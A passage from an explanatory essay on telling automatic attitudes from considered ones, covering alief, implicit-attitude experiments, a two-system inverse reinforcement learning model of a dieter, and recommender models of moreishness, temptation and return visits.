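If the observer starts with the three explanations equally likely and she refuses despite the certificate, the probability of the second belief falls from 33% to 7%. A defender of that explanation could reply that the belief affects only her movements, and that engineers' evidence can't change it and her bets don't reveal it. But a state that doesn't respond to evidence and plays no part in her bets or her reasoning has little in common with a belief, and calling it one would mislead anybody who wanted to change it.

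The carpet and the certificate cannot separate a desire to avoid fright from an automatic reaction, because both depend on seeing the drop and 20 × (−1) is the same number as −20. An advance decision might separate them. Suppose that the day before, the visitor says she expects to be terrified, decides that the view will be worth it and buys a non-refundable ticket. The next morning she can't make herself step onto the glass. A wish to avoid fright should have stopped her from buying the ticket, since she knew what was coming. Discounting is also a poor explanation, because the fright and the view are less than a minute apart. The automatic reaction is therefore the best of the three explanations, unless the fright was much worse than she had expected.

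Raising the stakes does little to help the observer distinguish the three explanations. If crossing would save her child, its value would far exceed a cost of 20, so all three predict that she will cross. The difference Gendler describes is in how she crosses, shuddering despite her certainty, and a model that records only whether people cross would miss it.

The three explanations also call for different kinds of help. A mistaken belief calls for accurate information. If the visitor would rather miss the view than be frightened, her refusal is sensible, and an assistant should suggest a lookout with a solid floor. If an automatic reaction is stopping her from doing what she wants, a certificate won't help, but she could look straight ahead or practise on a lower walkway. Gendler expects people who keep crossing to gradually lose the hesitation as they form new associations. If an assistant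 mistook the reaction for a desire, it would stop mentioning the walkway, and the visitor would miss the view she had paid for.

### Are ordinary mental states enough?

Jack Kwong doubts that these cases call for a new kind of mental state, as do Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino. They argue that ordinary states can explain them. For example, we could say that the visitor sees what looks like a drop, feels afraid and has an urge to step back. We don't have to combine the perception, emotion and impulse into an alief.

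Gendler anticipated a version of this objection. She replies that needing three words to describe an alief does not show that it consists of three states. She also suggests that beliefs and desires may develop out of simpler reactions that combine representation, feeling and movement, such as a baby's response to its mother. These replies show only that an alief could be a single state. It would help to know whether one part can change without the others. If a tranquilliser removed the visitor's fear but left the urge to retreat as strong as ever, the alief would look more like a bundle of separate states. Gendler makes her claim harder to test by allowing that some aliefs may involve no feeling or no movement.

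The observer can often leave that dispute unresolved. Even if ordinary fear keeps the visitor off a walkway that she wants to cross and is certain is safe, the model still needs a term for that fear, separate from her considered evaluation. The objection matters more when an ordinary state would respond to evidence or persuasion differently from the proposed second attitude, because the choice of explanation then changes what the observer should predict.

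Jennifer Nagel and Miri Albahari raise a different worry, that the cases are too varied to share one explanation. Gendler's own examples give this some support. The dizziness on the walkway comes partly from a conflict between the senses, because the person sees a drop but feels solid ground. The fudge involves no such conflict and simply looks disgusting. The search for the wallet involves neither fear nor disgust and looks like a habit that continued after it stopped being useful. An observer who estimated the weight of someone's automatic attitudes from her behaviour at the canyon would therefore have little reason to use the same weight for what she eats.

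Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed using one general category instead of several. That would avoid arguments about whether the visitor's state is really a belief. But a certificate would affect some states in the category and a carpet would affect others, so the model would still have to distinguish between them.

#### Whether automatic attitudes respond to reasons

Eric Mandelbaum argues that automatic attitudes, which psychologists call "implicit", respond to reasons. That would make them more like beliefs than associations. A mere association should change when two things repeatedly occur together, but not when someone offers a good argument. So if an attitude shifts after one good argument, it must be more than an association.

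Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, disagrees. He argues that beliefs have to be sensitive to logical form, including words such as "not" and "if", and that implicit attitudes seem not to be. For example, people understood the label saying "not poison", but the word "poison" still made them reluctant.

More recent work favours Mandelbaum on this point. *Logical operations shape the formation of implicit attitudes* (2025), by Kurdi, Mandelbaum and others, reports that negating an adjective can affect the attitude that people form. The two sets of results need not conflict. Petty and colleagues cite research in which people could sometimes turn "not clean" into "messy" when they heard the negation together with the description. They were less likely to do so when they first heard that John was clean and only then that this was false. Negation may therefore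 affect an automatic attitude in some sentences but not in others, so the observer has to test how far the attitude responds to reasons.

### What the experiments found

Most experiments on automatic attitudes compare what people say about something with how fast they respond to it. In the Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort words on a screen. At one stage, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. At another, the pairings are reversed. Researchers say people have an implicit preference for flowers if they sort faster and more accurately when flowers share a key with pleasant words. They measure explicit preference by asking people directly.

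Explicit and implicit measures of attitudes are usually correlated but seldom agree completely. Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019), in *Model-free and model-based learning processes in the updating of explicit and implicit evaluations*, note that the correlation is high for political candidates and often much lower for racial groups. A strict dual-attitudes model has trouble explaining why the measures correlate, while their divergence is hard to explain with a strict one-attitude model.

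Kurdi and colleagues asked whether the two kinds of evaluation learn in different ways. They took two ways of learning from computer science. A model-free learner stores one number for each option and adjusts it after each direct experience. A standard formula is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

A model-based learner stores what leads to what and works out an option's expected value when needed.

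In the experiments, people chose between two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. For some participants, choosing a Laapian led to a horizontal bar and a gain of 5 points, and choosing a Niffian led to a vertical bar and a loss of 5. They then watched the bars without the groups, and this time the horizontal bar led to the loss and the vertical bar to the gain. A model-based learner can immediately infer that Laapians are now worth −5, but a model-free learner keeps its stored value of +5 because it has not chosen a Laapian since the change.

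Across three studies with 2,354 participants in total, explicit evaluations changed after the reversal, but implicit ones did not. The result held when the researchers varied how often people saw the new outcomes, and when each bar had originally led to its usual outcome only 75% of the time. The automatic attitude seemed to reflect past rewards but not what the new information implied.

#### The reinterpretation of 2025

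Six years later, Kurdi helped to challenge that conclusion in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025). Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that participants had inferred more from the game than the researchers intended. A group that kept producing gains may have seemed kind, and one that kept producing losses may have seemed malicious. Because the outcomes changed while the groups were absent, participants had no reason to revise their view of either group's character. Someone who looks ahead would still prefer the kind group, since kindness matters far more in the long run than a few points in a game. The implicit preference could therefore have been model-based.

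Their first experiment repeated the earlier procedure, with 20 choices in the learning stage and 20 more observations for participants who saw the reversal. Those participants then chose the formerly winning group 0.43 standard deviations less often than before, and 0.58 less often than people who had not seen the reversal. So they had learned from the change, though only partly. But the instructions were to choose the group that would earn points, and someone can do that while liking the other group better. Melnikoff and Kurdi added separate questions about which group people preferred and which they thought was morally better, and the results supported their explanation.

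In the next two experiments, they redesigned the game so that participants would not draw such conclusions about character. This time, implicit evaluations did reflect model-based learning, on two different measures. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans in advance, and tested 2,572 people in total. These results are good evidence that automatic evaluations can reflect knowledge of what leads to what. So an observer who assumes, as some formal two-system models do, that the automatic attitude only stores past rewards may be modelling it wrongly.

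This result is compatible with people having two attitudes, since both could be based on predicted outcomes and still conflict. It does support a criticism of two-system theories by Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul. These theories describe one system as fast, automatic, associative and error-prone, and the other as slow, deliberate, rule-based and accurate, but Keren and Schul argue that the features in each set need not occur together. Melnikoff and Kurdi's participants made automatic evaluations that also relied on a model of the task.

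In reviewing earlier evidence, they warn that distracting people may not isolate the automatic attitude. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and their automatic reading of the word interferes. Giving them something else to remember can eliminate this interference, in which case the distraction has weakened the automatic process rather than the deliberate one. So an effect that disappears when people are distracted did not necessarily come from careful thought.

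### Two attitudes or one, expressed inconsistently

A gap between what someone says and how she reacts does not by itself show that she has two attitudes. In what Petty and colleagues call the single attitude model, memory holds one evaluation of each thing. A quick test picks up that evaluation, while a direct question picks up the evaluation plus whatever the person thinks of next. They give the example of someone who generally likes cake but turns down a slice because it smells odd. The smell can explain her refusal without assuming that she also has a stored dislike of cake.

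Petty and colleagues prefer a model between the one-attitude and two-attitude models. In their model, a person can have both good and bad associations with the same thing, and each may be tagged as true or false, or as more or less certain. An ex-smoker might still associate cigarettes with pleasure but tag that association as one to ignore. If she is tired or in a hurry, she may act on the association before she retrieves the tag. Their model predicts much of the same behaviour as the dual-attitudes model, without assuming that the two evaluations come from different kinds of learning.

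To show that one attitude is not enough, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes the automatic measure but not the considered one, and another does the opposite. A single dissociation is much weaker evidence because one measure may be less sensitive. Suppose both measures depend on one attitude, and a questionnaire registers any change in full, while a reaction-time test registers a fifth of it. An argument that improves the attitude by 1 raises the questionnaire score by 1 and the test score by only 0.2, which researchers could easily miss. But if something else raises the test score by 1 and leaves the questionnaire score unchanged, one attitude can't account for both results, because it would have had to improve by 5, which would also have raised the questionnaire score by 5.

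The 2019 experiments with the Laapians and Niffians do not pass this test, even on the original interpretation. Both kinds of learning changed explicit evaluations, but only one changed implicit evaluations, so neither changed implicit evaluations alone.

*Of Two Minds* (2006) reported a double dissociation. Participants learned about a man by reading descriptions of his behaviour while also being shown positive or negative words too briefly to notice. Their explicit attitudes followed the descriptions and their implicit attitudes followed the flashed words, even when the two pointed in opposite directions. This is the pattern the test requires, but it is hard to reconcile with the many later experiments, cited by Kurdi and colleagues, in which verbal information alone changed implicit evaluations. A large group of researchers, including Kurdi, has a registered replication in press, so the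 argument should not rest on the original experiment alone.

The eight experiments in *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, with 6,794 participants, also set out to move implicit and explicit evaluations of the same target in opposite directions. This could not happen if both measures reflected a single attitude and differed only in sensitivity. When participants predicted their own implicit evaluations in this situation, their predictions on average went in the same direction as their explicit evaluations. Asking people about their automatic attitudes may therefore yield only another report of their considered ones.

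Even a clear double dissociation shows only that behaviour depends on at least two quantities, not that memory contains two attitudes. The single-attitude model can explain the result if one intervention changes the stored evaluation, while the person corrects for the change in what she says, and another intervention changes only the correction. Time pressure does not distinguish the models, because both predict that a hurried person will fall back on her automatic evaluation. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to know which model is right, since both require two numbers and the observer has to find out what changes each of them.

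An observer can run a small version of the same test on the walkway. Before and after each change, he asks the visitor how many people the glass could hold and sees how far out she will go. Suppose the certificate raises her estimate from 50 people to 500 but she still won't leave the rim, while the carpet gets her to the far end without changing her estimate. Then her judgement of the glass and her willingness to walk on it respond to different things. An observer who had only asked whether she was afraid of heights, or only watched her stay on the rim, could not have learned this.

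## Fitting a two-system model to behaviour over time

A dieter orders a kale smoothie for tomorrow's snack. The next day, when she can choose again, she takes a donut. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) explains this reversal by giving her two reward functions, one for each attitude. The automatic attitude suggests an action, and the dieter can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. His method tries to infer both reward functions from her behaviour.

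### The dieter's choice

Her automatic reward is 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale. Her considered reward is −1 for the donut, which breaks her diet, and 1 for the kale. If she overrides the suggestion, she pays in proportion to the automatic reward she gives up:

control cost = ψ × (automatic reward of the suggested action − automatic reward of the action she takes)

The parameter ψ measures how hard it is for her to override the suggestion from her automatic attitude. She picks the action with the highest considered reward after subtracting ψ from every action except the suggested one. The donut is the suggested action, so it stays at −1, while the kale comes to 1 − ψ. She therefore picks kale if ψ is at most 2.

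When she chooses today for tomorrow, she discounts both rewards, but at different rates. Suppose a day's delay multiplies considered rewards by 0.99 and automatic rewards by 0.6. The donut now comes to −0.99 and the kale to 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so she picks kale if

ψ ≤ 2 × 0.99 / 0.6 = 3.3

If ψ is 3, she orders kale for tomorrow (−0.81 against −0.99) but takes the donut when she can have it now (−1 against −2). Her choice reverses in this way for any ψ between 2 and 3.3. Below 2 she picks kale both times, and above 3.3 she picks the donut both times, so an observer who sees no reversal can't conclude that she has only one attitude.

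The model also explains why people pay to remove their own options. Peysakhovich's example is paying a personal trainer to force you out of bed at 6am. This only makes sense for someone who would struggle to follow through on yesterday's plan. For the same reason, it makes sense for the dieter with a ψ of 3 to ask a friend to hide tomorrow's donuts.

### Plans with several steps

If the dieter has to walk to her snack, each step affects which snacks she can reach later. How hard it is to override the automatic system at one step therefore depends on what that system assumes about later steps. Peysakhovich considers a naive automatic system, which values each action as if its own valuations will determine every later step, and a sophisticated one, which values each action by what the dieter will actually do afterwards. In the earlier model of hyperbolic discounting, "naive" and "sophisticated"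 described a person's foresight about her own later choices, but here they describe only the automatic system's foresight.

Suppose she can turn off now, down a street with no shops, or walk on to a donut shop and refuse at the door. Refusing at the door takes effort ψ, which she discounts to 0.99ψ one step earlier. With a naive automatic system, turning off now takes only 0.6ψ, because the donut is still a step away and the automatic attitude discounts it heavily, so she turns off early. With a sophisticated automatic system, the route makes no difference, because she would refuse the donut anyway and so gives up nothing by turning off early.

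In the naive version, her reward at each step is

r2(s, a) − ψ × (V1*(s) − Q1*(s, a))

Here s is her situation, a is her action and r2 is the considered reward. V1*(s) is the total discounted automatic reward she could collect from s if she acted only on her automatic attitude. Q1*(s, a) is the same total if she first does a. She sums these rewards over time, discounting later ones at the considered discount rate.

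In the sophisticated version, she picks the plan that maximises

V2 + ψ × V1

where V1 and V2 are the discounted automatic and considered rewards that she will really receive from the plan. In both versions, Peysakhovich calls the result the compromise policy. He finds the naive version more plausible psychologically, but he leaves the question to experiments, since the two versions predict different routes.

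### Inferring both reward functions

To fit the model, a program searches for the rewards that make the recorded behaviour most likely:

1. Guess the automatic and considered rewards for each snack.
2. Calculate the automatic attitude's best plan from every position.
3. Use it to find the compromise policy and the value of every action.
4. Apply the Boltzmann rule to those values, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the recorded actions.
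5. Change the guess and repeat until the total stops improving.

For the sophisticated version, Peysakhovich's printed formula for the third step omits ψ. The values should come from V2 + ψ × V1, as they do in his planning algorithm. Without ψ, the program would fit every person as if her ψ were 1.

Even with the right formula, behaviour reveals only the product of ψ and the automatic rewards, just as it reveals only the product of reliability and reward under the Boltzmann rule.

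Peysakhovich tested the method on simulated dieters who walk around a grid until they reach either a donut or a kale smoothie. He set ψ to 5 and kept the discount factors of 0.99 and 0.6. A dieter who starts next to the donut eats it. In the sophisticated version, for example, the donut is worth −1 + 5 × 1 = 4 to her, and kale can't be worth more than 1. From five steps away, the donut is worth only −0.96 + 5 × 0.13 = −0.31, so she heads for the kale. In both versions, dieters who start in the corner take a detour around the donut, and the detour is much wider if the automatic system is naive.

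He then generated 50 walks for each kind of dieter, with starting points all over the grid, and fitted three models to each set. The results are averages over 16 repetitions.

| Model used by the observer | Dieter with a naive automatic system | Dieter with a sophisticated automatic system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational, one reward function | Wrong: she values donuts | Wrong: she values donuts |
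| Two attitudes, naive automatic system | Correct | Wrong |
| Two attitudes, sophisticated automatic system | Snacks in the correct order | Correct |

The rational model goes wrong because the dieters who start near the donut eat it, which the model can only explain by giving donuts a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this model would bring donuts to someone whose considered attitude is against them. The correctly specified models inferred a positive automatic reward for donuts and a negative considered one. Adding a second attitude doesn't guarantee the right inference, though, since the naive model made the same mistake as the rational one when the automatic system was actually sophisticated.

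The test was easy in several ways. The simulated dieters behaved exactly as the two-attitude models assume, Peysakhovich gave the observer the true discount factors, and there were only two snacks to value. Even so, search methods that improve a guess by small steps got stuck on poor answers, so he used a slower method that keeps many guesses at once and combines them. His results show that a two-attitude model can recover considered rewards that a rational model gets wrong, but they are not evidence that people plan this way.

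### When a second attitude is redundant

The dieter's reversal depends on her two discount rates being different. If they are the same, her behaviour contains no trace of the second attitude. Peysakhovich does not derive this, but it follows from his formulas. In the sophisticated version, with one discount factor γ for both attitudes, the quantity she maximises becomes

V2 + ψV1 = Σ γ^t × r2 + ψ × Σ γ^t × r1 = Σ γ^t × (r2 + ψr1)

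where r1 is the automatic reward and t counts steps from now. This is what a rational person maximises if she has a single reward function, r2 + ψr1. With a ψ of 3, the donut is worth −1 + 3 = 2 to that person and the kale is worth 1. She takes the donut today and orders another for tomorrow. The dieter does exactly the same, and nothing she does reveals that her considered attitude favours kale.

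The naive version looks different at first. But Q1*(s, a) is the automatic reward for the action plus the discounted value of the situation s′ that it leads to:

Q1*(s, a) = r1(s, a) + γ1 × V1*(s′)

Substituting this into her reward at each step gives

r2 + ψr1 + ψ × (γ1 × V1*(s′) − V1*(s))

The first two terms are the rational person's reward again. The last term gives the dieter a bonus when she arrives somewhere with good automatic prospects and takes it back when she leaves. If both attitudes discount by γ, then over two steps, from s0 through s1 to s2, these terms add up to ψ times

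(γV1*(s1) − V1*(s0)) + γ × (γV1*(s2) − V1*(s1)) = γ²V1*(s2) − V1*(s0)

and the middle situation has dropped out. Over a whole walk, everything cancels except −ψV1*(s0), which depends only on where she started. Researchers call an adjustment of this kind potential-based shaping. It changes the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount, so it affects neither her best plan nor the probabilities under the Boltzmann rule.

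So if the discount rates are equal, both versions predict the same behaviour as one rational person with the reward r2 + ψr1. An observer can drop the second attitude if the aim is only to predict the dieter in similar situations, but needs it to help her. Hiding the donuts would serve her considered attitude, but it would be a nuisance to a rational person who behaves the same way.

#### What happens when the rates differ

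With different discount rates, the bonuses in the naive version no longer cancel. At every step, the dieter in effect pays

ψ × (γ2 − γ1) × V1*(s′)

for being somewhere with good automatic prospects. In the grid world, this charge is 5 × 0.39 × 1 = 1.95 next to the donut but only about 0.25 five steps away. That is why she gives the donut such a wide berth.

As long as the grid stays the same, though, an observer could explain her behaviour with one reward function, by saying that she likes eating donuts but hates being near them. The rational model in Peysakhovich's test couldn't represent this because it gave rewards only to the two snacks. To tell the explanations apart, the observer could lock the donut in a glass case. She should then walk straight past if she had been keeping her distance to avoid eating it, but still take the detour if she hates being near donuts.

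#### Data that can separate the attitudes

If the discount rates differ, the observer should offer the same two snacks at different delays to separate the automatic reward from the considered one. With a ψ of 3, the automatic reward counts 3 times as much as the considered one for a snack now, 1.8 times for a snack tomorrow and 1.1 times for one the day after. Choices at a single delay can't separate the two rewards, however many there are. The office worker's snack machine always delivers at once, so the observer could learn only the sum r2 + ψr1 from a thousand purchases.

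Two delays aren't enough either. At a delay of t, the dieter's overall preference for the donut over the kale is

γ2^t × (considered gap) + γ1^t × ψ × (automatic gap)

This formula has four unknowns, counting ψ and the automatic gap as one, so the observer needs at least four delays even if the dieter's reliability is known. The formula also stays the same if its two terms swap places, so the observer has to assume that the automatic attitude is more impatient to decide which term is the considered attitude.

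If the discount rates are equal, varying the delay doesn't help separate the two attitudes, so the observer has to vary something else, such as ψ. For example, ψ might be higher when the dieter is tired and finds it harder to override the automatic suggestion. Suppose she prefers kale by 1 when rested and the donut by 1 when tired, and the observer knows that ψ is 1 when she is rested and 3 when she is tired. The automatic gap must then be 1 in favour of the donut and the considered gap 2 in favour of kale. If ψ were really 3 and 5, the same choices would imply a considered gap of 4, so the observer needs an independent measure of how hard it is for her to override the suggestion. Alternatively, the observer could change something that affects only one attitude, as the carpet and the certificate did on the glass walkway.

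### Scrolling and session length

Observers often have much cruder data, such as how long someone spent on an app. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach. In their model, a platform that wants to make its users happy can still make them worse off by misreading their behaviour.

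Suppose a man watches short videos in the evening. The model describes his session with four numbers:

- v̄ is the average considered value of a video while he is still interested.
- W is the value of what he would otherwise do with the time it takes to watch a video. It is 1 here.
- q is the probability, after each video, that he still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
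- p is the probability that a video sets off an automatic response, so that he watches the next one without deciding to. They call this moreishness.

On average he wants 1/(1 − q) videos. Once he has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to him, but he keeps watching until one of them fails to set off the automatic response. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average. Therefore

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

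considered utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In this model, foresight comes from the considered system. The user knows how his sessions tend to go, and he opens the app only if he expects to be no worse off for it.

| Feed | Value per video | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Considered utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 1.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
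| Interests him for longer (q = 0.923) | 1.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 1.5 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Padded videos (q = 0.95) | 1.2 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Even more moreish (p = 0.9) | 1.5 | 10 | 9 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from 11 videos to 14, but one makes him better off and the other worse off. Each extra video he wants adds v̄ − W, or 0.5, and each extra one he doesn't want subtracts W, or 1. If the value per video stays the same, a longer session is better for him only if the share of extra videos he wants is greater than W/v̄, which is two thirds here.

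In the last row, a session would leave him 4 worse off, so he stops using the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". If a platform kept making its feed more moreish, sessions would lengthen to 15 videos and then drop to zero without warning. They prove that if only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

They also prove that when the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and a lower value per video. The padded videos are an example of the second case. He wants to finish the series, but one short video would have served him better.

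Moreishness isn't always bad, because what makes a video hard to stop watching can also make it more enjoyable. Suppose that raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raises the value per video from 1.5 to 1.7. He then watches one unwanted video per session, but his utility rises from 5 to 6.

#### Why a full record of sessions is not enough

A platform also records the length of every session, but in this model even those lengths can't show whether he wanted to keep watching. Suppose one feed is the more moreish feed from the table, with a q of 0.9 and a p of 0.8, and another has a q of 0.8, a p of 0.9 and videos worth 3 each. On average, he wants 10 videos and watches 4 more on the first feed, and wants 5 and watches 9 more on the second. Sessions of every length are exactly as common on both feeds, because a session's length is the sum of a wanted part and an unwanted part, and swapping q and p only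 swaps the two parts. His average utility is also 1 on both feeds.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If the man's answers reported his considered utility accurately, the averages would be:

| Session length | Feed with q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | Feed with q = 0.8, p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 video | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 videos | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 videos | 1.1 | 0.7 |
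| 30 videos | 4.4 | −5.7 |

A very long session is usually long because of whichever part tends to last longer. When q is greater than p, that is the part he wants, so his satisfaction eventually rises with session length; when p is greater, it eventually falls. A platform could therefore use a few thousand survey answers to interpret millions of sessions that nobody rated.

The platform could also ask people how much they had wanted to watch. If they wanted 10 videos and watched 14, then p/(1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8.

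The platform can also learn from the number of users, without asking them anything. Suppose another man's alternative to watching is worth 1.2 per video instead of 1. The original feed gives him a utility of 1.8, but the more moreish one would give him −1.8, so he leaves. The platform then sees longer sessions from fewer people, which suggests that the feed has become more moreish. The platform can also insert a suggested break. People who still want to watch will carry on afterwards, but those who were only watching automatically get a chance to stop. If many people leave at the break, they probably weren't enjoying themselves.

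All of this is theoretical. The model treats every video in a feed as a random draw from the same pool and leaves out habits that build up over months. It is mainly useful for showing that a platform could misread its users even with unlimited data and good intentions.

### Return visits

The man's decision to open the app the next day may be more deliberate than his decision to watch one more video. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, therefore ignore session length and use return visits as the signal of considered utility. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user either comes or stays away. Agarwal and colleagues instead let each visit raise the rate of later visits by an amount that fades with time. Such a model is called a Hawkes process, and seismologists use it for aftershocks. The rate of visits at any moment is

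base rate + Σ over past visits [α1 × β1 × exp(−β1 × time since visit) + α2 × β2 × exp(−β2 × time since visit)]

The first term in the brackets is the automatic part. The average number of extra visits it causes, α1, depends on how moreish that session's content was for this user. The second term is the considered part, and α2 depends on how useful the content was. The rates β1 and β2 determine how quickly each effect fades, and β1 is larger. In most of the simulations β1 is 4 and β2 is 1. If we measure time in days, only 2% of the automatic effect is left after one day, but 37% of the considered effect is. Clickbait might therefore bring him back the same evening, and a good cookery lesson at the weekend.

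Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough visits will reveal what a user finds moreish and what he finds useful, provided that the fading rates β1 and β2 differ. This difference lets us separate the two kinds of preference, as the difference in discounting did for the dieter. In their simulations, estimates of both kinds were very poor when the rates were equal and improved sharply as the difference between them grew. Recommendations based on the estimated utility were as good as the simulation allowed. Recommendations based on moreishness and utility combined, a proxy for engagement, gave the user about half as much utility, even when moreishness and utility were only slightly opposed.

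The method needs a lot of data. The simulations that varied the fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. A real person who opened the app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling users who behave alike, but the pooled users would have to share attitudes. The proof also assumes that what people see does not depend on when they visited before, but many real feeds adapt to the timing of past visits.

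A more basic problem is that the method labels whatever fades slowly as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, in which someone might keep coming back for years to an app that does him no good. The method would count those visits as evidence of utility. It can also underestimate utility. Someone who finds a flat through a property app has no reason to open it again, so his most useful session might be his last. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together, and they expect the method to be a better guide than engagement, even if the model is only roughly right. They tested it only on synthetic data, so nobody yet knows whether it is.

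In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulate addiction-like behaviour. Their simulated users combine a habitual system, which learns from past rewards, with one that plans ahead. A recommender that both encouraged use and discouraged long sessions led to less addictive behaviour than one that only encouraged use. But they chose the balance between the two systems instead of inferring it from behaviour. They also assume that the habitual system is model-free, which Melnikoff and Kurdi's experiments call into question.

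### Ratings and choices together

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that no behavioural signal can reveal what people would like their preferences to be, and that a recommender which respects those wishes could hardly avoid asking users about them. Asking doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because an answer may also reflect temptation. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, deal with this by assuming only that ratings reflect temptation less than choices do. They describe each film by its enrichment, which is its real value to the viewer, and its temptation, which is its immediate appeal:

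choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

where f is greater than c. This is another way of varying how much the automatic attitude counts. Suppose c is 0.4 and f is 0.8. A documentary with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2 gets a choice score of 5.2 and a rating score of 8.4. A thriller with an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 9 gets 7.0 and 5.0. The viewer picks the thriller but gives the documentary a better rating. An observer who knows c and f can solve the two equations for each film and recover its enrichment and temptation.

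The most enriching film is sometimes the wrong one to recommend, because the viewer may not watch it. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Suppose the viewer's alternative is to scroll through social media, which has a choice score of 6 and an enrichment of 1. He will scroll if the app recommends only the documentary, but if it recommends the thriller, he will watch it and get an enrichment of 4. If the alternative with a choice score of 6 is instead revising for an exam, the app should leave the thriller out, because he would watch it rather than do something more valuable.

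Anwar and colleagues report that their recommender did better than ones that ignored temptation, in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings. But nobody can observe enrichment directly, so any test on real viewers depends on an assumption about what their ratings mean.

### When users try to steer the algorithm

People use their behaviour to influence what they see next, whereas the models so far treat it only as a response to content. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' work. In its model, the considered system decides whether to engage with an item and the automatic system decides for how long. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The app maximises listening time. If the singer's songs keep her listening for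 20 minutes on average and calm music for 5, she has to refuse the singer's songs more than three quarters of the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the app.

She enjoys the songs, so each refusal means giving up some pleasure now for a benefit that comes only later. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile for her only if she looks far enough ahead. If she doesn't, the app goes on playing what keeps her listening. She may have to look a long way ahead, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show that she doesn't want a song, can shorten that horizon considerably.

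Such users make inference harder. The woman turns down songs she likes because she wants to change what the app plays tomorrow. An observer who assumed her refusals simply reflected her taste would conclude that she dislikes the singer, and might stop recommending the songs in the evening, when she would be glad to hear them.

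## Choosing which attitude the system should serve

Suppose an observer has fitted Peysakhovich's model to the dieter, and every number is right. As before, her considered rewards are −1 for a donut and 1 for kale, her automatic rewards are 1 and 0, and ψ, the difficulty of overriding the automatic attitude, is 3. An assistant has to order her afternoon snack. The model predicts that she would take the donut if she chose on the spot, but whether the assistant should order one depends on a normative assumption about which attitude to serve.

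### Five ways to settle the conflict

The simplest rule is to serve the considered attitude and order kale. The rule relies on the observer's assumption that the more patient attitude is the considered one.

The assistant could instead give the considered attitude a weight of w and the automatic attitude the rest:

value of donut = −w + (1 − w) = 1 − 2w

value of kale = w

It then orders kale if w is greater than one third. Giving the two attitudes equal weight is meaningless until somebody decides how to compare their scales. With these numbers, an equal split favours kale by 0.5 to 0. But a ψ of 1 with an automatic reward of 3 for the donut would predict exactly the same choices, and an equal split would then favour the donut by 1 to 0.5.

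A more cautious assistant would act only where both attitudes agree. It could order a fresh donut rather than a stale one, but it could not choose between donuts and kale, which is where she needs help. Doing nothing may not be neutral either. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a cafeteria, imagined by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so she influences what they eat whether she wants to or not.

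Asking the dieter seems more respectful, but her answer may depend on when the assistant asks. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. When ordering for the following week, the dieter might likewise ask for kale at one o'clock and a donut at four.

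Finally, the assistant could follow her own view of how to settle such conflicts. She might tell it to ignore anything she says about donuts after three o'clock, except on birthdays. This rule is more informative than a single order, but it too may depend on the time of day when she gives it.

### The case for the considered attitude

The dieter can explain why she wants to eat kale, and she stands by the explanation when she thinks about it. She regards the craving as something that happens to her. An assistant that orders kale is acting on reasons she herself would give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related case for models in which people use limited thinking time sensibly. Such models give more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation, so their inferences are closer to how someone would act if she were more thoughtful and better informed.

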